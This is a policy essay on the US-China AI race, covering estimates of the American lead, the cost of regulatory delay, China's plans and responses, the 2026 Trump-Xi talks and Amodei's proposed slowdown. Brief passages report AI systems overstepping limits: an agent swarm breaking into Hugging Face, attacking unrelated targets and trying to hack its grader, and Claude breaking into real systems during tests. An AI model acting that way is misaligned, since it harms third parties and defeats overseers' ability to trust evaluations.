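Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks all three are false. Much of the dispute is about whether the American lead is longer than the delay that rules would cause.

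### How long the lead is

David Sacks said in June 2026 that America was six to nine months ahead of China and could lose its lead by overregulating (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already arrived at a similar figure. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics. It used different models' answers to the same questions to estimate how able each model was and how hard each question was. DeepSeek's model did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

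DeepSeek's own published results implied a gap of only two months. But CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some used questions that were not public. On one private test of software engineering, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and the best American model scored 78 percent. Chinese models look closest to American ones on tests that both have nearly mastered, such as a mathematics contest on which the scores were 97 and 100 percent.

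Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The American lead over China may have narrowed in the first half of 2026. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on hacking tests. Two Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at building the visible parts of websites. But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of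 the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

By December the gap looked wider again. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Models Ahead Again?"), cited an index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. The index had switched in October from older tests, on which the same Kimi model had ranked fourth, to harder ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested the gap might reach nine months.

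Some estimates give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret because a few points on a test could represent a month's work or a year's. Abiri relies on an estimate that the gap fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence, using its own measure, found an average gap of 10 to 15 percent over a later 12-month period and then 6 percent in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

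Eight months is a reasonable central estimate of the American lead, and four months is a low one. Rivals soon match each American model, as Abiri says, but American companies have kept releasing better ones. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American. The United States has therefore stayed months ahead for years, though domestic rules could still shorten that lead.

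### What rules cost a frontier developer

California's SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, with no waiting period and no requirement that an official approve a model before its release. The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must test them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft, but don't need permission to release them. The act also applies to Chinese companies that sell in Europe. In May 2026, Axios reported that the European Parliament had agreed to weaken and delay the EU's AI rules.

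The financial cost is probably small for the largest companies. If complying with both laws took 100 full-time employees at $500,000 each, a deliberately high guess, it would cost $50 million a year. That is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $80 billion Microsoft planned to invest in 2025. The same amount would be a serious expense for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in this year's federal preemption bill, because it would take a tenth of that revenue.

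The industry's political spending suggests that some of its leaders expect rules to cost much more than that. Donors gave Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes state AI laws, more than $140 million, enough to cover the assumed cost for nearly three years. They may be less worried about the paperwork in SB 53 than about lawsuits or later, stricter laws.

Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed companies up, but his evidence comes mostly from other industries. In Britain, financial firms that tried out products under a regulator's supervision got authorization 40 percent faster than usual. Both groups were regulated, so this doesn't show that regulated firms move faster than unregulated ones. Abiri also praises the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, but a review that long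 would still use up the whole American lead in AI.

Abiri is more persuasive when he draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford to explain why Europe trails America in technology. Bradford gives more weight to Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets than to its digital laws. Money and chips also explain much of the gap between America and China. Abiri cites figures showing that private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House China committee in April 2026, said that limited capital and American export controls were leaving Chinese labs short of computing power.

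If Biden's AI order had seriously slowed American companies, the American lead should have grown after Trump revoked it in January 2025. CAISI put the lead at eight months in April 2026, close to Epoch AI's earlier average of seven. This is weak evidence, because the two measures differ and Biden's order required fairly little of companies, but it gives no sign that deregulation lengthened the lead.

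### China's own rules

The clearest case of a regulator holding back a leading model comes from China. Abiri recounts that the search company Baidu had to withhold its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, from the public for roughly six months in 2023 while officials completed a security assessment.

The assessment was part of China's new regime for generative AI. The first draft of the rules would have required a licence before any launch and held companies to an accuracy standard that no chatbot could meet. Regulators dropped both requirements from the final version, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They kept security assessments, compulsory filings about algorithms, and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". Reuters called the final rules "far less onerous" than the draft and reported that they applied only to products for the public.

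Approval then became much quicker. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. According to Abiri, most leading models received approval within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

China's binding rules were in force more than two months before Biden signed his AI order, so Sacks was wrong to suggest, in January 2025, that Biden had burdened American companies while China left its own alone. Abiri cites ERNIE Bot's delay to show that China is no "wild west", but he also cites the softened draft to show that Beijing, too, gives up oversight for speed. These two points are hard to reconcile. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, whom he quotes, thinks China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

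Chinese rules also do not necessarily cover the dangers that worry Americans. A company can comply with censorship rules and still release a model that helps hackers. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code for cyberattacks.

In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. This is only a plan so far. But China had binding rules the whole time DeepSeek and Moonshot were coming within months of the American frontier, so rules of that kind evidently did not stop its companies from catching up.

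### Comparing the delay with the lead

Trump's order of June 2026 and its earlier draft supply two realistic delays, 30 days and 90 days. Both reviews were voluntary, but the comparison below treats them as compulsory. It also assumes that:

- American companies are eight months ahead, or four in the low case.
- Every leading American company has to wait, and no Chinese company does.
- Each month of waiting costs a full month of the lead.
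- Companies keep working on their next models while they wait.

| Rule | Assumed delay | If the lead is eight months | If the lead is four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | One week, a guess, because the law has no waiting period | Nearly eight months left | Nearly four months left |
| The review in Trump's signed order | One month | Seven months left | Three months left |
| The review in the earlier draft | Three months | Five months left | One month left |
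| A wait like ERNIE Bot's | Six months | Two months left | China leads by two months |
| A review like the one for new drugs | Ten months | China leads by two months | China leads by six months |

On these assumptions, the transparency laws that states have passed would barely affect the lead, and a 30-day review would preserve most of it. A licensing system that took six months or more could eliminate America's lead, so companies have reason to fear licensing. Their argument is much weaker against SB 53. In June 2026, the government's export controls took Fable 5 off the market for about 18 days, longer than the 14-day review some in the industry had wanted.

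A rule that delays releases would reduce the lead much less than one that halts training, even if both impose the same wait, because companies can keep working while a release is under review. If a developer released two major models a year and had to stop work for a month each time, it would lose two months every year, and an eight-month lead would be gone in four years. If it only had to postpone each release by a month, its releases would come a month later than otherwise, but the delay would not grow.

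If domestic rules delayed American AI companies by a month, the United States would probably lose less than a month of its lead. In the December 2026 essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese AI into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. They think the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Chinese labs can't distil a model that its developer hasn't released, so delaying an American release may also delay them. The size of that delay is uncertain because nobody knows how much of Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation.

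### Where this estimate may be too low

Many small state rules could add up to a large delay. If ten states each required a two-week review, refused to accept one another's results and made companies complete the reviews one after another, a release would be 20 weeks late, more than half of an eight-month lead. This is a good reason to make state laws match or to replace them with one federal standard, but a poor reason to have no standard. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill suggests that they can accept several similar state laws.

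Rules may also harm small companies more than large ones. Abiri concedes this in discussing the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis. The act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. About 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering certain mortgages and credit lines.

Frontier safety laws usually exempt small developers, but a fast-growing start-up could cross the threshold before it had enough lawyers to handle compliance. This could affect the national lead as well as competition, because newcomers sometimes find better methods. DeepSeek, for example, was little known in America until it released R1. Exempting small developers and then increasing their duties gradually would address much of the problem.

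The hardest argument to answer is that a short lead may matter far more if AI speeds up its own development. Qi suspects that this speedup has already begun and may explain why American companies are pulling ahead.

If American and Chinese AI both improve tenfold a year and China is eight months behind, American models are about 4.6 times as capable at any moment, on whatever scale measures the improvement. A one-month delay in American development reduces that to 3.8 times. If both improve a hundredfold a year, the advantage is about 21.5 times, and the same delay reduces it to 14.7. The delay removes about a third of the advantage instead of a sixth, so critics of regulation are right that waiting does more damage when AI improves faster. But the advantage left after the delay is still about three times as large as the advantage at the slower rate with no delay.

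The United States might lose even less from a delay because of its advantage in computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, America could use that power to run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so it could slow down for a while and still move quickly afterwards. The argument fails if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. Parrack discusses both objections.

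### Whether speed is worth more than safety

Even if rules shorten the lead, they may be worth having. Abiri argues that racing without them makes a country less safe, first through disinformation and cyberattacks, then through biological weapons, and eventually through AI that nobody controls. His disinformation argument has little to do with frontier developers, since most of the remedies he discusses, such as labels showing where a video came from, depend on social media platforms. His case is stronger on biological weapons, because a model that helps people make them is dangerous whichever country it comes from.

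People who oppose slowing AI development can answer that American rules won't stop models developed elsewhere from gaining such abilities. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, so an American law could do little to keep it from attackers.

If Chinese developers match the newest American models four to eight months later and give theirs away, testing the American models becomes more useful, because banks, hospitals and software companies can learn from the results what they will soon face. A government that used one of those months for testing would give up some of its lead, but it would know much better what to repair in the remaining months.

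## China's aims and its response to American measures

Most versions of the China argument include a claim about Beijing, such as Altman's claim about an "AGI Manhattan Project", Wang's about Chinese spending, and Lehane's about China overtaking America by 2030. Readers can check such claims against China's published plans, budgets and export rules, though these can't rule out a secret programme.

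### What the official plans ask for

The date 2030 comes from the AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in July 2017. It called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). So Lehane was describing a real ambition. The plan also covered military uses, but most of it concerned industry, research and public services.

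Xi Jinping emphasized independence from foreign suppliers in a speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, on 25 April 2025. Earlier that month, Washington had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. According to the official report of the session, Xi called for progress on high-end chips and basic software so that China would control its own AI systems. He wanted to use the "new whole-nation system", the party's term for concentrating state, university and company resources on one goal. He also wanted AI development to be strongly oriented toward applications, and he warned of unprecedented risks.

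The plans that followed focus mostly on applications. The State Council's AI+ initiative of August 2025 aims to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 70 percent of the relevant parts of the economy by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer points out that the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term for AGI is less dramatic than the English one, since it can equally mean general-purpose AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

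American controls may have shaped these plans. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks that Chinese labs would be unwise to bet everything on computing power and AGI because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is why Beijing is cautious, it might become less so with plentiful chips. But AI+ closely resembles Internet+, a 2015 programme to spread internet technology through the economy, so the preference for applications predates the chip controls by at least seven years.

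Transformer also argues that a serious state project to build AGI would need to centralize computing power, which Beijing has made no concerted move to do. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence that China is not competing, because Washington hasn't centralized computing power either. Private companies are doing most of the racing in America, so the fairer comparison is between American and Chinese companies.

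### Chinese companies, the army and the money

Some Chinese companies want AGI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Beijing model developer Zhipu have said so. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". It is therefore harder now than in 2025 to defend Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race to superintelligence is a story told almost exclusively in the West.

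Chinese researchers still disagree more than American ones do about how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), think AGI will have to interact with the physical world.

Xi Jinping told the party congress in October 2022 that China should speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. That supports the companies' premise that Beijing expects military power from AI, but an army can want better drones and faster command systems without trying to build superintelligence.

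Wang's claim that China was spending three times as much as the United States can't have been right for AI as a whole. In 2024, the year after he made it, private investors put almost twelve times as much into American AI as into Chinese AI. He may have meant government money, which is hard to count in China because cities, state banks and investment funds all supply it. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, according to Transformer. In January 2025, Beijing set up a national AI investment fund with about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). That is four and a half times the Pentagon's request, but it has to last for years and is about a tenth of what Microsoft alone planned to invest in 2025.

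The Chinese companies' budgets are smaller than their ambitions suggest. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. 华侨网's *前沿模型能力加速躍升 AI治理迎來新考驗* (2026) ("Frontier Models Leap Ahead, and AI Governance Faces a New Test"), which carries a report by the state news agency Xinhua, has more recent figures. In September 2026 Alibaba announced a new AI chip and a plan to expand its data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, twice the capacity that OpenAI's Stargate project was working toward in 2025. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it expected to commit at least $518 billion to cloud computing and other infrastructure.

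The companies are right that China wants to lead in AI and that some Chinese labs want AGI. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the further claim that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, for which there is much less evidence.

### What China did after American measures

Beijing has often acted soon after Washington, but some of its measures have other explanations:

| Date | Chinese action | What came before | Evidence that one caused the other |
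|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Required licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in chips | The American chip controls of October 2022, followed by Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines | Moderate. The timing fits, but Beijing denied aiming at any country |
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Wider American chip controls, announced the day before | Strong. The ban singled out the United States |
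| Early 2025 | Told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported | No single American act | Weak. Officials were reportedly worried about leaks |
| Summer 2025 | Told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20 | Washington's decision to allow sales again, and Lutnick's remark about addiction | Strong for the remark |
| October 2025 | Announced licences for many foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips | The extension of American export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, ten days earlier | Strong. Both governments suspended their measures in the same deal |
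| January 2026 | Began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders | The purchase itself | Strong, but Beijing was responding to a company |
| 2026 | Withheld approval for large imports of Nvidia's H200 | Washington's decision to allow the sales | Moderate. The policy also helps Chinese chipmakers |
| 17 November 2026 | Promised any necessary countermeasures | The American rule on remote access to chips, issued the day before | Strong for the promise. No specific countermeasure had become public by early December |

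China's clearest responses are its restrictions on materials. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment, so it can put pressure on American industry much as Washington uses chips to put pressure on China. The October 2025 rules are the best example because Beijing was also willing to undo them. After talks in Kuala Lumpur that month, China suspended the rules and the United States suspended its restrictions on affiliates. In September 2026 both presidents endorsed an extension of the results of those talks, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

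Beijing was probably bargaining, since it suspended a measure when Washington did the same. But the bargain included tariffs as well as technology, so it isn't possible to say how much of Beijing's response was about AI.

China began trying to replace American chips long before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up its main semiconductor investment fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan. A second round in 2019 raised about 204 billion, and a third in May 2024 raised 344 billion, about as much as the first two combined. The fund was already growing before the controls and grew faster afterwards. The controls probably affected buyers more, because they gave Chinese developers a reason to put up with Huawei's worse chips.

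The travel advice and the Manus review are attempts to keep talent and technology in China. They resemble Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down American labs, and Beijing might have taken both steps even without American export controls. Manus had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it, and Chinese officials reviewed whether the sale broke China's export rules. Meta's competition with other American companies for AI products led to the review without any decision by Washington.

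ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington in November 2026 of repeatedly stretching the definition of national security. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes him calling the American rule on AI chips "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" that contradicted what the two countries had agreed. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Xi received Trump two days after Guo's remarks.

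American measures have changed what China exports, which chips it buys and probably how fast it builds its own, but they have not visibly changed its aims for AI. In 2017, five years before the chip controls, China set the goal of leading in AI by 2030. Its 2025 and 2026 plans continued an older policy of applying technology in the economy.

### Rivalry as a selling point in China

Chinese companies have also used the rivalry to argue for policies that would benefit them. Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the speech-recognition and AI company iFlytek, is a member of China's national legislature. In March 2024 he proposed a national plan for general AI that would concentrate resources on catching up with America and develop models on domestic computing systems. The United States had put iFlytek on its trade blacklist in 2019, and the company was training its models on Huawei chips, so it stood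 to gain from such a plan, much as OpenAI stood to gain from the requests Lehane made a year later.

Zhipu's case is more ambiguous. Washington blacklisted the company in January 2025, and within about three months investment groups owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had put money into it. The cities may have wanted to support a company that America was trying to hold back, but Chinese cities were competing for AI companies anyway, and Zhipu was one of the best known.

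Liu had less leverage than an American executive in one respect, because the Chinese government already wanted technological independence and did not need a company to suggest it. It also decides which companies get approval, land and state loans. A Chinese executive who talks about national self-reliance may be asking for a favour, or repeating the official line to stay out of trouble.

### How Beijing reads American companies

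In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, but only as far as America could without losing its lead over China. He also asked for tighter chip controls. Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder sound global governance. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), an article in the party-owned newspaper *Global Times*, reported his remarks with comments from Chinese experts.

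Two days later the same newspaper argued that American companies that wanted a slowdown and American politicians who refused one were on the same side. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026) quotes experts who thought that both groups wanted to contain China. One of them, the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua, predicted, "No company will actually slow down". Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy, thought Americans assume that other countries will do to them "what they would do to others".

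The *Global Times* chooses which experts to quote, and these articles were in English, so they mainly show what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. Even so, they are consistent with what Patell and Guest expected China to do, which was to treat American companies and the American state as one opponent. Amodei had made this easy by saying that America could risk the slowdown only while it stayed ahead.

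Chinese writers also know that the companies and the government disagree. In an essay on technological change and global governance, Zhou Li (2026) wrote that Washington was treating AI as a tool of national security, citing among other evidence Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's push for leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5 percent of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. But Zhou also cited the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and saw deep contradictions within the American government over who should control AI.

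State media treat American companies' warnings about AI more favorably than their policy advice. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a *Global Times* report from 10 September that relayed three Anthropic researchers' fears that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Chen's article argues that the winner of a race would still face the dangers, citing Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. A columnist for *The Straits Times* thinks Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026).

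In one account, American rhetoric weakened the case for caution inside China. Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is a single secondhand remark, and Chinese officials have since said more about safety. But it describes what critics of the China argument fear most, which is that talk of a race in one country discredits advocates of restraint in the other.

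### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website republished the warning on 27 November, so its editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

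According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It still falls short of a change in policy. The essay quotes Xi several times, but none of the quotations is as strong as the warning about survival. Qing Yuan wants legal safeguards, early warning and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, but does not ask anyone to slow AI development.

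Most of the essay is about diplomacy. Qing Yuan blames "certain countries" for repeated rounds of export controls, which have reduced trust and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay came out hours before the American rule on remote access, so this criticism refers to earlier measures. Qing Yuan also opposes putting one country's security above that of others. This is close to how Herz and Jervis described the security dilemma, but Beijing has objected to American alliances in the same words for years. Since trust is low, Qing Yuan would begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

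A government that believed the warning could seek agreements or try to master the technology first. American executives have drawn both conclusions from similar fears, so the essay does not show which course Beijing will choose. But it weakens the claim, made by some advocates of racing, that Chinese leaders don't understand the danger and that talking to them about it is pointless.

### The talks of 2026

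Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They first met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, during the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They agreed to begin talks on AI between their governments. The talks would be the first of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), though Biden's officials had held a round in Geneva in 2024. Specialists consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina project, were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

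Asia Times (2026) reported in July that some Chinese commentators took the American interest in talks as a sign that Washington was afraid of losing, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month.

Bessent made the first detailed proposal on 20 September, at a meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Under it, each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans kept chip export controls off the agenda, although they were the issue Beijing had most wanted to reopen.

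China accepted the idea within days. During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two leaders agreed to start a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

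On 10 November, Bessent described larger aims for the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. American companies had spent much of the year arguing about whether such tests would help China.

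The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said they would create "joint guardrails".

The Chinese record is more cautious and doesn't mention military decisions or guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The understanding Bessent described would be much broader than Xi and Biden's 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge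 of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

These talks suggest that cooperation is still possible despite American pressure. Beijing condemned the chip rule on a Tuesday and discussed AI safety two days later with the president responsible for it. However, the agreements have required little of either government, and neither has given up any chips, models or weapons. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that remained. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the relationship. Keeping chips out of the September talks probably made it easier to agree on an incident channel, but left the two governments with no agreed way to discuss the measures that China objects to most.

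## When companies themselves ask for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their request was more ambitious than the regular dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to two months later.

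The letter doesn't mention China. It describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Companies had usually given that pressure as a reason to hurry, but the employees wanted tools that would let everyone slow down together. Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that companies need ways to prove they are keeping their promises, and that the science of doing this is still young.

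If officials believed in the race mainly because companies told them about it, that belief should have weakened when the companies changed their position. The next four months were only a partial test of this, because Amodei, who led the call for a slowdown, never dropped the China argument.

### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

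His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

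Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down, and it had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. Axios reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call.

Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also let the government block risky training, and it would require a company to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

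Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

### How the lead limits the slowdown

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes Amodei's September essay as saying that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei thought such projects would run the risks American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he wrote, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

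This makes export controls part of the safety plan, because a longer lead leaves more time for caution. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. In the November essay, he again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also supported the three chip bills in the defence package, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

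Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger. But the American lead was probably about eight months, so under his own condition the United States could not safely take even one extra year by itself. Anthropic hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be long enough, but much of it would come after the six to 12 months in which he expected the danger to become acute.

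The wait he proposed in November could also use up the lead quickly. If a company built two much stronger models a year and made no progress during each wait, it would lose four to six months a year, and an eight-month lead would last 16 months to two years. The real loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to restrain China.

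In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk that far would take many years, longer than any plausible American lead. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as America could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland's group also cares about losing to China, but would first take a risk to find out whether Beijing would reciprocate.

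Bauschard asks what Amodei means by a lead. A country can be ahead in cyberattacks and behind in robots, and a company's best model may fall behind within a month. The definition matters more for a slowdown than for a general warning, because someone has to decide when the lead has run out. Published estimates of the lead range from four to nine months, so an official who dislikes delay can choose the lowest.

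### The replies that cited China

In June, before Amodei's essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A few days before the essay, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). The essay cited Bessent with approval on the danger of a Chinese lead. Bessent replied that AI labs should be accountable for what they create but that America had to stay ahead, Qi reports, citing Reuters.

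House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and his essay specified that pacing would not halt training. Unlike Johnson, he was warning by November that the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

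On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defended the president's posts about the race that week. Trump had softened his tone by early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

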